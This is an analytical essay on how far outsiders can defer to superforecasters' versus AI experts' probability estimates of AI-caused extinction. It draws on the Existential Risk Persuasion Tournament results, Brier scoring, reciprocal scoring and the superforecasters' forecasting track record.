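# How much weight superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe deserve

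## Superforecasters, AI experts and what it means to defer

Superforecasters are people who have scored among the most accurate entrants in large forecasting tournaments, where the questions mostly concern geopolitics and resolve within months. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of superforecasters and a group of AI experts, recruited for their knowledge of AI risk, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 0.38% and the median AI expert answered 3%. The institute counted any fall of the world population below 5,000 as extinction.

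Both numbers are small, but the experts' is about eight times the forecasters', which is enough to reverse decisions. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but sacrifice 1% of everything extinction would destroy. It would be well worth taking if the experts' figure is right, but would lose more than it saves if the forecasters' is.

Most people who see these estimates cannot settle the matter by working through the arguments, which depend on how AI systems come to pursue goals, how fast their abilities will grow and how well governments would react. They have to decide whom to believe, and how much. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard description of this problem. A novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other, and he has either no opinions of his own on the subject or too little confidence in them to use them to test the experts. He is left to judge the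 experts themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later discussion of Goldman's problem, describes judging the issue directly as extremely unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage over the novice in doing so. Many readers of the XPT results are somewhere between Goldman's novice and an expert. They follow part of the argument and hold a rough opinion, but have little confidence in it.

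### How someone becomes a superforecaster

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 the team competed in a forecasting tournament created and funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on questions such as whether a certain leader would leave office by a certain date, and updated them as news came in. After each season the project named roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, now runs a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, and recruits new superforecasters from the users with the best records.

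People become superforecasters by scoring well on their predictions. A superforecaster may be a retired engineer or a pharmacist, and nobody checks whether she knows anything about the subject of the next question. The XPT's organisers chose its AI experts for their knowledge of the risk, and no one had first tested their predictions.

### Brier scores and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average over all questions:

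$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that did not gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her score is 0.065. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Some publications add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so figures from different places need a check before anyone compares them.)

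Calibration measures only whether events happen as often as a forecaster's probabilities imply. If she said 20% on fifty questions, about ten of those events should have happened, and the same match should hold at every other probability she uses. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of a tournament's questions resolve "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Tournaments rank people by Brier score because it also rewards telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't.

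Calibration is the most natural reason to trust someone's probabilities. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, explains that if a predictor's 30% events have happened 30% of the time, one can project that frequency forward and treat her next 30% as a signal of the real chance. He adds that this notion of calibration is no use for matters that occur only once. Human extinction is the extreme case. If it has not occurred by 2100, the forecasters' median of 0.38% will have a Brier score of 0.000014 and the experts' median of 3% a score of 0.0009, a difference too small to matter in any ranking. Survival would be evidence for the forecasters' figure over the experts' by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. The two groups would have to give these same figures for some 87 separate risks, none of which occurred, before the evidence favoured the forecasters by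 ten to one.

### Deference, and the reasons for it

Deference means moving one's own probability towards another person's because that person holds it. If an outsider lowers her estimate because she finds a forecaster's reasoning sound, she has learned from an argument. She has deferred only if she would also have lowered it after seeing the forecaster's probability without the reasoning.

Complete deference has a simple formula. Let P be the outsider's probability, H the hypothesis that AI causes extinction by 2100, and x the number that the expert reports. Then

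$$P(H \mid \text{the expert reports } x) = x$$

An outsider who defers to an expert adopts the expert's estimate as her own. This works with one expert, but Roussos observes that it fails with two who disagree. Nobody can hold both 0.38% and 3%, and an outsider who defers to each in turn ends up with whichever estimate she heard last. She must either choose one group or move only part of the way toward each group's estimate.

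Scott Alexander described a partial move of this kind on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, when the XPT results came out in 2023. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, found that both groups were far below him, and lowered his estimate to 20–25%. That move covered between a quarter and two fifths of the distance to the superforecasters in percentage points, but only 8 to 14% of it in log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which the step from 10% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 1% to 0.1%). How far he deferred therefore depends on the scale, and the choice of scale matters a great deal with probabilities this small.

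In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) treat deferring to someone as preferring that she make your decisions, using her probabilities, to making them yourself with your own. An outsider who defers to the superforecasters in this sense has agreed in advance to reject the 1% precaution described above. Dorst and colleagues also allow deference to be local, so one can trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about unrelated subjects. An outsider can therefore let superforecasters place her bets on next year's elections without deferring to them on AI. She would need a further reason to trust them on that subject too.

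In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall (2004) distinguished two reasons for this kind of trust. He was writing about why objective chances should guide belief, but the distinction also applies to people. We can defer to someone because she has more information, as when we ask a neighbour who was at home whether a parcel came. Or we can defer to her because she is better at judging what a given body of information supports, as when a junior doctor takes puzzling test results to a senior colleague who has never met the patient.

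Superforecasters claim to be skilled at forecasting, and their scores show that, on the questions they faced, they weighed public information better than nearly everyone else who had access to it. AI experts mainly offer knowledge of the systems, the technical literature and the ways in which safety measures fail. Some of them may also be good at turning that knowledge into probabilities, but a publication record doesn't test this. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has both a large stock of true beliefs in the field and the methods to apply it to new questions. By that standard, each group has documented about half of what an outsider wants. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described the corresponding worries in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.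 Superforecasters may not know enough about the topic, and experts may be biased towards overestimating the risks. The XPT brought the two groups together partly in the hope that knowledge and forecasting skill would combine, but they hardly converged.

Skill at weighing evidence is hard to separate from knowledge of a subject in practice. Superforecasters look things up, often for hours, and their skill at weighing evidence about ceasefires may partly be a feel for how ceasefires go. The distinction still matters, because deferring to forecasters' skill does not mean copying their number. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that someone who completely trusts an advisor's judgment should believe what they expect the advisor would believe if she also had their extra evidence. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% before the release of ChatGPT. An outsider reading it in 2026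 has four more years of evidence about AI, so if she trusts their skill, she should adopt her best guess at what they would say after seeing that evidence. The 2022 figure alone does not settle whether that guess should be close to 0.38% or well above it.

### Five checks for an outsider

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He does not present the list as complete, but it makes a good checklist for the XPT.

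Goldman suspects that track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. He argues that novices can use them because a statement that only an expert can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some method that the rest of us lack. This is harder to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to check a prediction that came true. An outsider has to rely on questions that have resolved and judge how similar they are to the one she cares about. "What the geopolitical track record covers" discusses the questions that earned superforecasters their title, and "How superforecasters have done on AI questions" discusses questions closer to AI catastrophe.

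An expert's premises usually come from within the field, so a novice can neither confirm them nor tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from the course of a debate. If one side answers every point the other makes, while its own points go unanswered, that is evidence that it knows the subject better, but only weak evidence, because well-coached speakers can give the same impression. Outsiders can look for this pattern in the long written exchanges between people who worry about AI and people who don't. "Why the two groups disagree" covers what those exchanges turned up.

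Outsiders are most likely to go wrong in how they weigh agreement. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds evidence. Suppose expert X is four times as likely to believe a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false (80% against 20%). X's belief then multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by four. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, the two opinions together still multiply the odds by 0.64/0.16, or four, so Y adds nothing. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong, the factor rises to 0.64/0.08, or eight. It therefore matters little how many of the XPT's 169 participants gave estimates near 0.38% or near 3%, and much more whether each of them would have noticed a mistake the others made. Goldman thinks people in the same intellectual field very commonly draw on the same third parties.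 There is reason to suspect this of both groups here, since superforecasters share a habit of starting from historical frequencies and specialists in AI risk have read many of the same authors. "What was asked and what each group answered" gives the head count and the spread within each group, and "Who was selected into each group" discusses how independent the members were.

Credentials are one kind of third-party appraisal, and Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since a university awards a degree when the candidate has mastered what its examiners believe. The title of superforecaster is an odd credential by this standard because it depends on how events turned out rather than on examiners' opinions. For the same reason, it certifies nothing about AI. An AI expert's publications do bear on AI, but they are mainly evidence that reviewers in the field thought the work was good,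 and if the field as a whole leans one way, so do its reviewers.

An expert's interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out about. Goldman's example is a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because it also affects the members' agreement and their praise for one another. Someone who chose a career in AI risk probably thought the risk was high before learning most of what she now knows. A superforecaster built her reputation on questions where the dramatic outcome usually didn't happen, and may wrongly apply the same expectation to AI. "Who was selected into each group" covers both suspicions and what the credentials are worth. "Setting the weights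 and using the result" turns the results of the five checks into numbers, and "How far the evidence supports deference" gives the verdict on deference.

People who have worked through some of this list have reached three different answers. Some would defer mainly to the superforecasters, since they are the only group whose accuracy anyone has measured. Others give the superforecasters' number almost no weight, because they think the measured accuracy does not extend to a new technology and find the forecasters' reasons for doubting the danger poor. A third group trusts no such number from anybody, arguing that people have no demonstrated ability to put probabilities on unprecedented events. Karger concedes part of this last point, saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. He still wanted them on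 record, so that people who argue about AI policy can say which number they start from.

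## What was asked and what each group answered

### The tournament

The figures of 0.38% and 3% come from 169 people who spent the summer and autumn of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, with a focus on AI, disease, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's publications give different numbers of superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the full paper has 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The paper's count is correct. Its 80 experts divide into 32 on AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and Hadshar's table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is more than her total of 80. The experts' figure for AI extinction comes from only 29 AI experts, a much smaller group than the superforecasters who answered.

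In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers said teams would write explanations good enough to change other people's minds. Over four stages, participants revised their own forecasts as they discussed the questions with a team. Each team wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

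Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The format may be part of the reason. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The institute reports medians, so a few careless answers can't change the result much. But the two medians are closer to opinions collected separately from two groups than to the disagreement that would remain after a thorough debate.

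### The medians

For each danger, participants estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
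| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, about 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The experts put over a third of their extinction risk before 2050, and the superforecasters put less than a tenth of theirs there. So the groups disagree about timing as well as the total, and someone deciding what to do in the next two decades faces a proportionally much wider disagreement than the 2100 figures suggest.

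Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The institute describes the two groups as most similar on nuclear war, measured in percentage points, but in ratios they were hardly closer there than on AI. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so part of the gap on AI may reflect how readily a person assigns a sizeable probability to any disaster.

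The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. Seven people put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the other superforecasters and AI experts, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The few highest answers alone would put the mean of all the answers above 1.5%, so the choice to report medians matters.

Even the median is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Of the 88 superforecasters who answered the extinction question, 78 later filled in the closing survey. Hadshar gives the tournament median of those 78 as 0.225%, against 0.38% for all 88. Leaving out ten people lowered the median by about two fifths, though nobody's forecast had changed. Counting only the 21 AI experts who completed the survey lowered their median from 3% to 2%. It is safer to read 0.38% as "a few tenths of a percent" and 3% as "a few percent".

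### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournament scoring is a poor fit for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, the XPT instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

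A participant gave her own probability for an event, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. The institute scored her on how close these two predictions came to the groups' actual answers. Suppose her own estimate was 10%, but she expected superforecasters to say 0.5% and AI experts 4%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she would have scored well even though her own estimate was far above both.

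The argument that this score indicates accuracy has two steps. First, someone who can predict well-informed people's conclusions must understand the evidence much as they do. Second, if well-informed people as a group are close to the truth, someone who shares their understanding will be close to it too. The second step is the weak one for AI, because if the group is wrong, the method rewards people for predicting its errors. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores go with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

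In both groups in the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, which is below the median superforecaster's 0.38% and less than a tenth of the median AI expert's 3%. Anyone who believes the scores measure accuracy should therefore estimate a lower risk than the median superforecaster did.

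This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the median of five people is just the middle person's answer. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, but Hadshar reports that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know how their colleagues think.

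Another explanation is that people tend to assume others see things roughly as they do. Most participants in the tournament gave low figures, so this habit would hurt the scores of those who gave high ones, whether or not they were right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts. They take this as a sign that participants sought evidence to confirm their views when the prospect of being proved wrong was remote. That may be correct, but I would expect a minority that was right about AI to misjudge other people's forecasts in the same way.

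### How the wording moves the answers

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers varied far more with the phrasing of the question than anyone's did with expertise or forecasting skill. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter a 600,000-fold drop.

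Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, and listing very rare events encourages very small numbers. The institute had not tried the second format on the tournament's participants when it published the results. One of its employees, replying in a personal capacity to comments on the announcement, expected the format to affect participants less than it had affected the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter, because a tenfold shift in either group alone would exceed the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

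The background material on AI risk also showed participants seven earlier estimates before they gave their own. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The experts' medians of 3% for extinction by 2100 and 5% for catastrophe by 2050 are close to the most common estimate. The list could have raised sceptics' estimates towards 5%, but it could also have lowered those of worried participants, if they took 10% as the highest reasonable answer. Every participant had access to the same list, so the data can't separate these effects.

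The XPT had no question about the chance that humans permanently lose control of their future while most of them survive. This is the largest omission, since many people who worry about AI fear that outcome most. Among the teams' main reasons for low answers were that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to put the chance of extinction well below that of catastrophe, as both groups did, but they have little bearing on whether humans would keep control.

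Loss of control is harder to turn into a question with a clear answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up project, run in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The institute first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It settled on extinction or unrecoverable collapse because it could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia". The project also asked about declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. Its nine superforecasters were chosen for their scepticism, so they can't represent the 88 in the earlier study.

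### Good Judgment's review of the Carlsmith report

A different group of superforecasters did answer a question about loss of control. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on whether AI systems that seek power are an existential risk. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. Twenty-one took part, and Good Judgment's summary dates from May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

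Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. The superforecasters then estimated the same six probabilities.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
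|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power with very damaging effects (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
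| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that the systems would arrive and that controlling their goals would be hard. They were less pessimistic than he was about what would happen next, especially about whether a damaging failure would grow into permanent disempowerment.

The superforecasters' answer to the last premise is odd as a forecast because it implies that if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly everyone, the result would probably not be an existential catastrophe. That is largely a judgment about what counts as a catastrophe, and a good record of forecasting elections and ceasefires doesn't give anyone special authority on that question. Keeping their first five answers but using Carlsmith's for the sixth would more than double their overall estimate.

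The 1% that Good Judgment reported also depends on how one combines the answers. Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives 0.2%. The two results can differ because the group's typical answers to six separate questions may not match any one member's answers. Carlsmith's own figures do multiply to his overall estimate of about 5%.

Good Judgment also asked the group about AGI. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2070. In the XPT's closing survey, a separate group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 on the same condition. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two, and the higher one covers a broader outcome, since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction.

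Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. He wrote that their written arguments had not changed his view much, and that he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

### Samotsvety and Metaculus

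Some skilled forecasters give higher numbers. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group with a strong record, and Scott Alexander, who runs a yearly prediction contest, has singled it out for doing well two years in a row. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published an aggregate estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions) would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. It gave an 81% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, by the same year. The newsletter Future Matters reported that the same exercise gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6% on a similar question.

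Samotsvety's 25% came from eleven members, whose answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Some of them had been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, before they joined. The five who had not been gave an aggregate of 14%. Prior commitment may therefore explain part of Samotsvety's high figure, but 14% is far above any superforecaster median for a comparable outcome. At the time of Hadshar's comparison, the community forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction, which put them between the XPT's two groups.

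The eleven forecasters chose to work together, so they are a poor sample of good forecasters, and their question was broader than the XPT's. Still, their answers show that not everyone with a good forecasting record who thinks about AI puts the risk at a fraction of a percent.

### Is there a superforecasters' number?

When the XPT asked superforecasters for the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, they gave a few tenths of a percent, and those with the best reciprocal scores gave about a tenth of a percent. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Both groups' estimates were well below those of the specialists they were compared with. The figures are consistent, since existential catastrophe is a broader outcome than extinction, but they are not interchangeable, and most misuse of the XPT comes from treating them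 as if they were.

The superforecasters put the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 800 million people at 2.13%. The most common error is to quote 0.38% as their estimate of an AI disaster. They gave no figure for permanent loss of control, so Good Judgment's numbers are a better starting point for readers who worry mainly about that.

The confidence intervals in the XPT paper describe how precisely the tournament measured the median superforecaster's answer. Some readers mistake narrow intervals for a sign that the forecasters were sure of themselves. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper limit of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the lower. Recruiting more superforecasters would narrow the interval further, even if every one of them was guessing.

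The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, although some people also cite superforecasters' low estimates as evidence that they think AI risk can be ignored. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the closing survey only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

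According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, outcomes are known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. All 38 are short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy, and none of their outcomes bears directly on the 0.38% estimate.

Even Good Judgment's group, which answered after the XPT had closed, had seen no AI developments later than the first months of GPT-4. These figures may therefore not reflect what superforecasters think today, although people sometimes cite them that way.

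## What the geopolitical track record covers

How much of the superforecasters' skill carries over to a question about 2100 depends on what exactly their record measured.

### The Good Judgment Project

In IARPA's tournament, five research teams forecast the same events under the same scoring rule. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that the teams recruited more than 25,000 people, who made well over a million predictions on matters such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The questions covered events a few weeks to several months ahead (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*). *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers the first two years, draws on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about only 199 events. The number of events is more relevant than the number of forecasts for judging whether a group was skilled or lucky.

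AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. These margins reflect the project's whole method, which included training, teamwork and algorithms for merging forecasts. The superforecasters' own advantage was smaller, at about 25% to 30% over the project's prediction market, where participants traded on the outcomes.

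That advantage lasted. Some people in the top 2% of a large field will be there by luck, and their scores should fall back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters did not fall back in either of the next two years, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. This is the best evidence that superforecasters have real ability. But the project had also put them into elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams were more likely than others to share news and question one another, so their later scores reflect teamwork as well as individual talent.

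Some of the habits behind those scores are of little use for a question about 2100. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* reports that cognitive ability, open-mindedness and political knowledge predicted accuracy, as did how long people deliberated and how often they updated. Frequent updating helps a lot when a vote is six weeks away and the news changes every few days, but it can't help much with an estimate about the end of the century that someone settles on over a single summer.

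### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. It dates from November 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Many people have since repeated it as a finding about generalists and experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the consultancy Arb Research (2022), examines the evidence and finds less support than the claim suggests.

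Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues made the only detailed comparison. It covers 139 questions from US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market that also appeared in the public tournament between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored about 0.15 on these questions and the analysts' market about 0.23 (lower is better), making the project's method 34.7% more accurate. Ignatius can't have relied on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, say they do not know what he had seen.

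The winning method in Goldstein's comparison drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment has confirmed that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone. The confusion also appears in academic work, where *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites the study as showing that superforecasters beat US analysts by roughly 30%.

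The two sides also combined their members' opinions differently. The analysts traded in a market, apparently with little volume, and the market price served as their forecast. The Good Judgment Project asked people for probabilities and combined the answers with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better psychological test results. The algorithm then "extremised" the average, pushing it towards 0 or 1, because people usually hold different pieces of evidence and an average doesn't reflect their combined strength.

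A small example shows how much this step can matter. Suppose a crowd's average is 70% on a set of questions, and such events in fact happen about 84% of the time. The crowd's expected Brier score is then 0.152. One common formula replaces the average p with

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With a = 2, it turns 70% into 84%, and the expected score falls to 0.131, a 14% improvement, without anyone in the crowd learning anything or changing their mind.

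In Arb Research's like-for-like comparison, the gap is much smaller. When the project's forecasters traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning algorithm from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it. Part of the 34.7% gap may also come from the poll's scoring rule, which neither market used. On questions that could close early, that rule rewarded participants for giving higher probabilities than they believed.

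The comparison shows that members of the public without secret information matched professionals who had it, at least when both groups used markets. It doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts, though there is indirect evidence that the superforecasters were strong. In the tournament's fourth year they had their own market, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that it did as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts the year before. Atanasov (2023) adds that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how their answers are combined. That makes it less likely that the project won through its algorithm alone, but it doesn't establish how large the superforecasters' lead over analysts would have been.

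The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, pointed out in reply to Arb Research that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may have treated the market as a game. It is also unclear how the market compares with analysts' normal work. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, asked experienced analysts to turn the wording into probabilities, and concluded that the market was more accurate. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the reports' scores depended heavily on who translated the wording, since the interpreters' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362.

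Arb Research found few studies that compare skilled generalists with domain experts. The one it rated best found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters. That is a fair defence of superforecasters, but it also means there is little evidence for preferring them to specialists, even on the kinds of question where they do best.

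The 34.7% margin also shouldn't be applied to the XPT because it was measured for a method that weighted forecasts by past accuracy and extremised them. The XPT's 0.38% extinction estimate is a plain median of 88 answers.

### Forecasts over five to 25 years

Evidence on longer horizons is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched old forecasting exercises for predictions at least ten years ahead and concluded, in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many of the predictions were too vague to check, or the data to check them were hard to find, and forecasters rarely attached probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 prediction that the world's population would grow by 55% to 6.35 billion in 2000. Readers can check this against census figures, but they can't judge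 the forecaster's calibration without a stated probability or range.

Tetlock started collecting scorable predictions in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the questions resolved within one, three or five years. Experts in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. Forecasts that looked further ahead were less accurate. The "dilettantes" in the main experiment had PhDs in neighbouring subjects, and undergraduates did far worse than either group, so the book does not show that talented amateurs match experts, though people often cite it as proof that they do.

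A few of the book's questions ran for 25 years, and the last of them could not be scored until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chances that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a similar list and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted forecasters as experts if the topic was central to their careers. By that standard, there were four experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988, and eleven on proliferation and nine on borders in 1997. The rest were highly educated generalists. None were superforecasters, because the term did not yet exist.

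The researchers picked topics where long-range skill had a chance to appear because change is slow and its causes are partly known. Three countries became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives the average Brier scores and, for comparison, the score of a forecaster who always states how often such events turned out to happen. That score is hard to beat, because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

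| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Always the true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Border change | Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Always the true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

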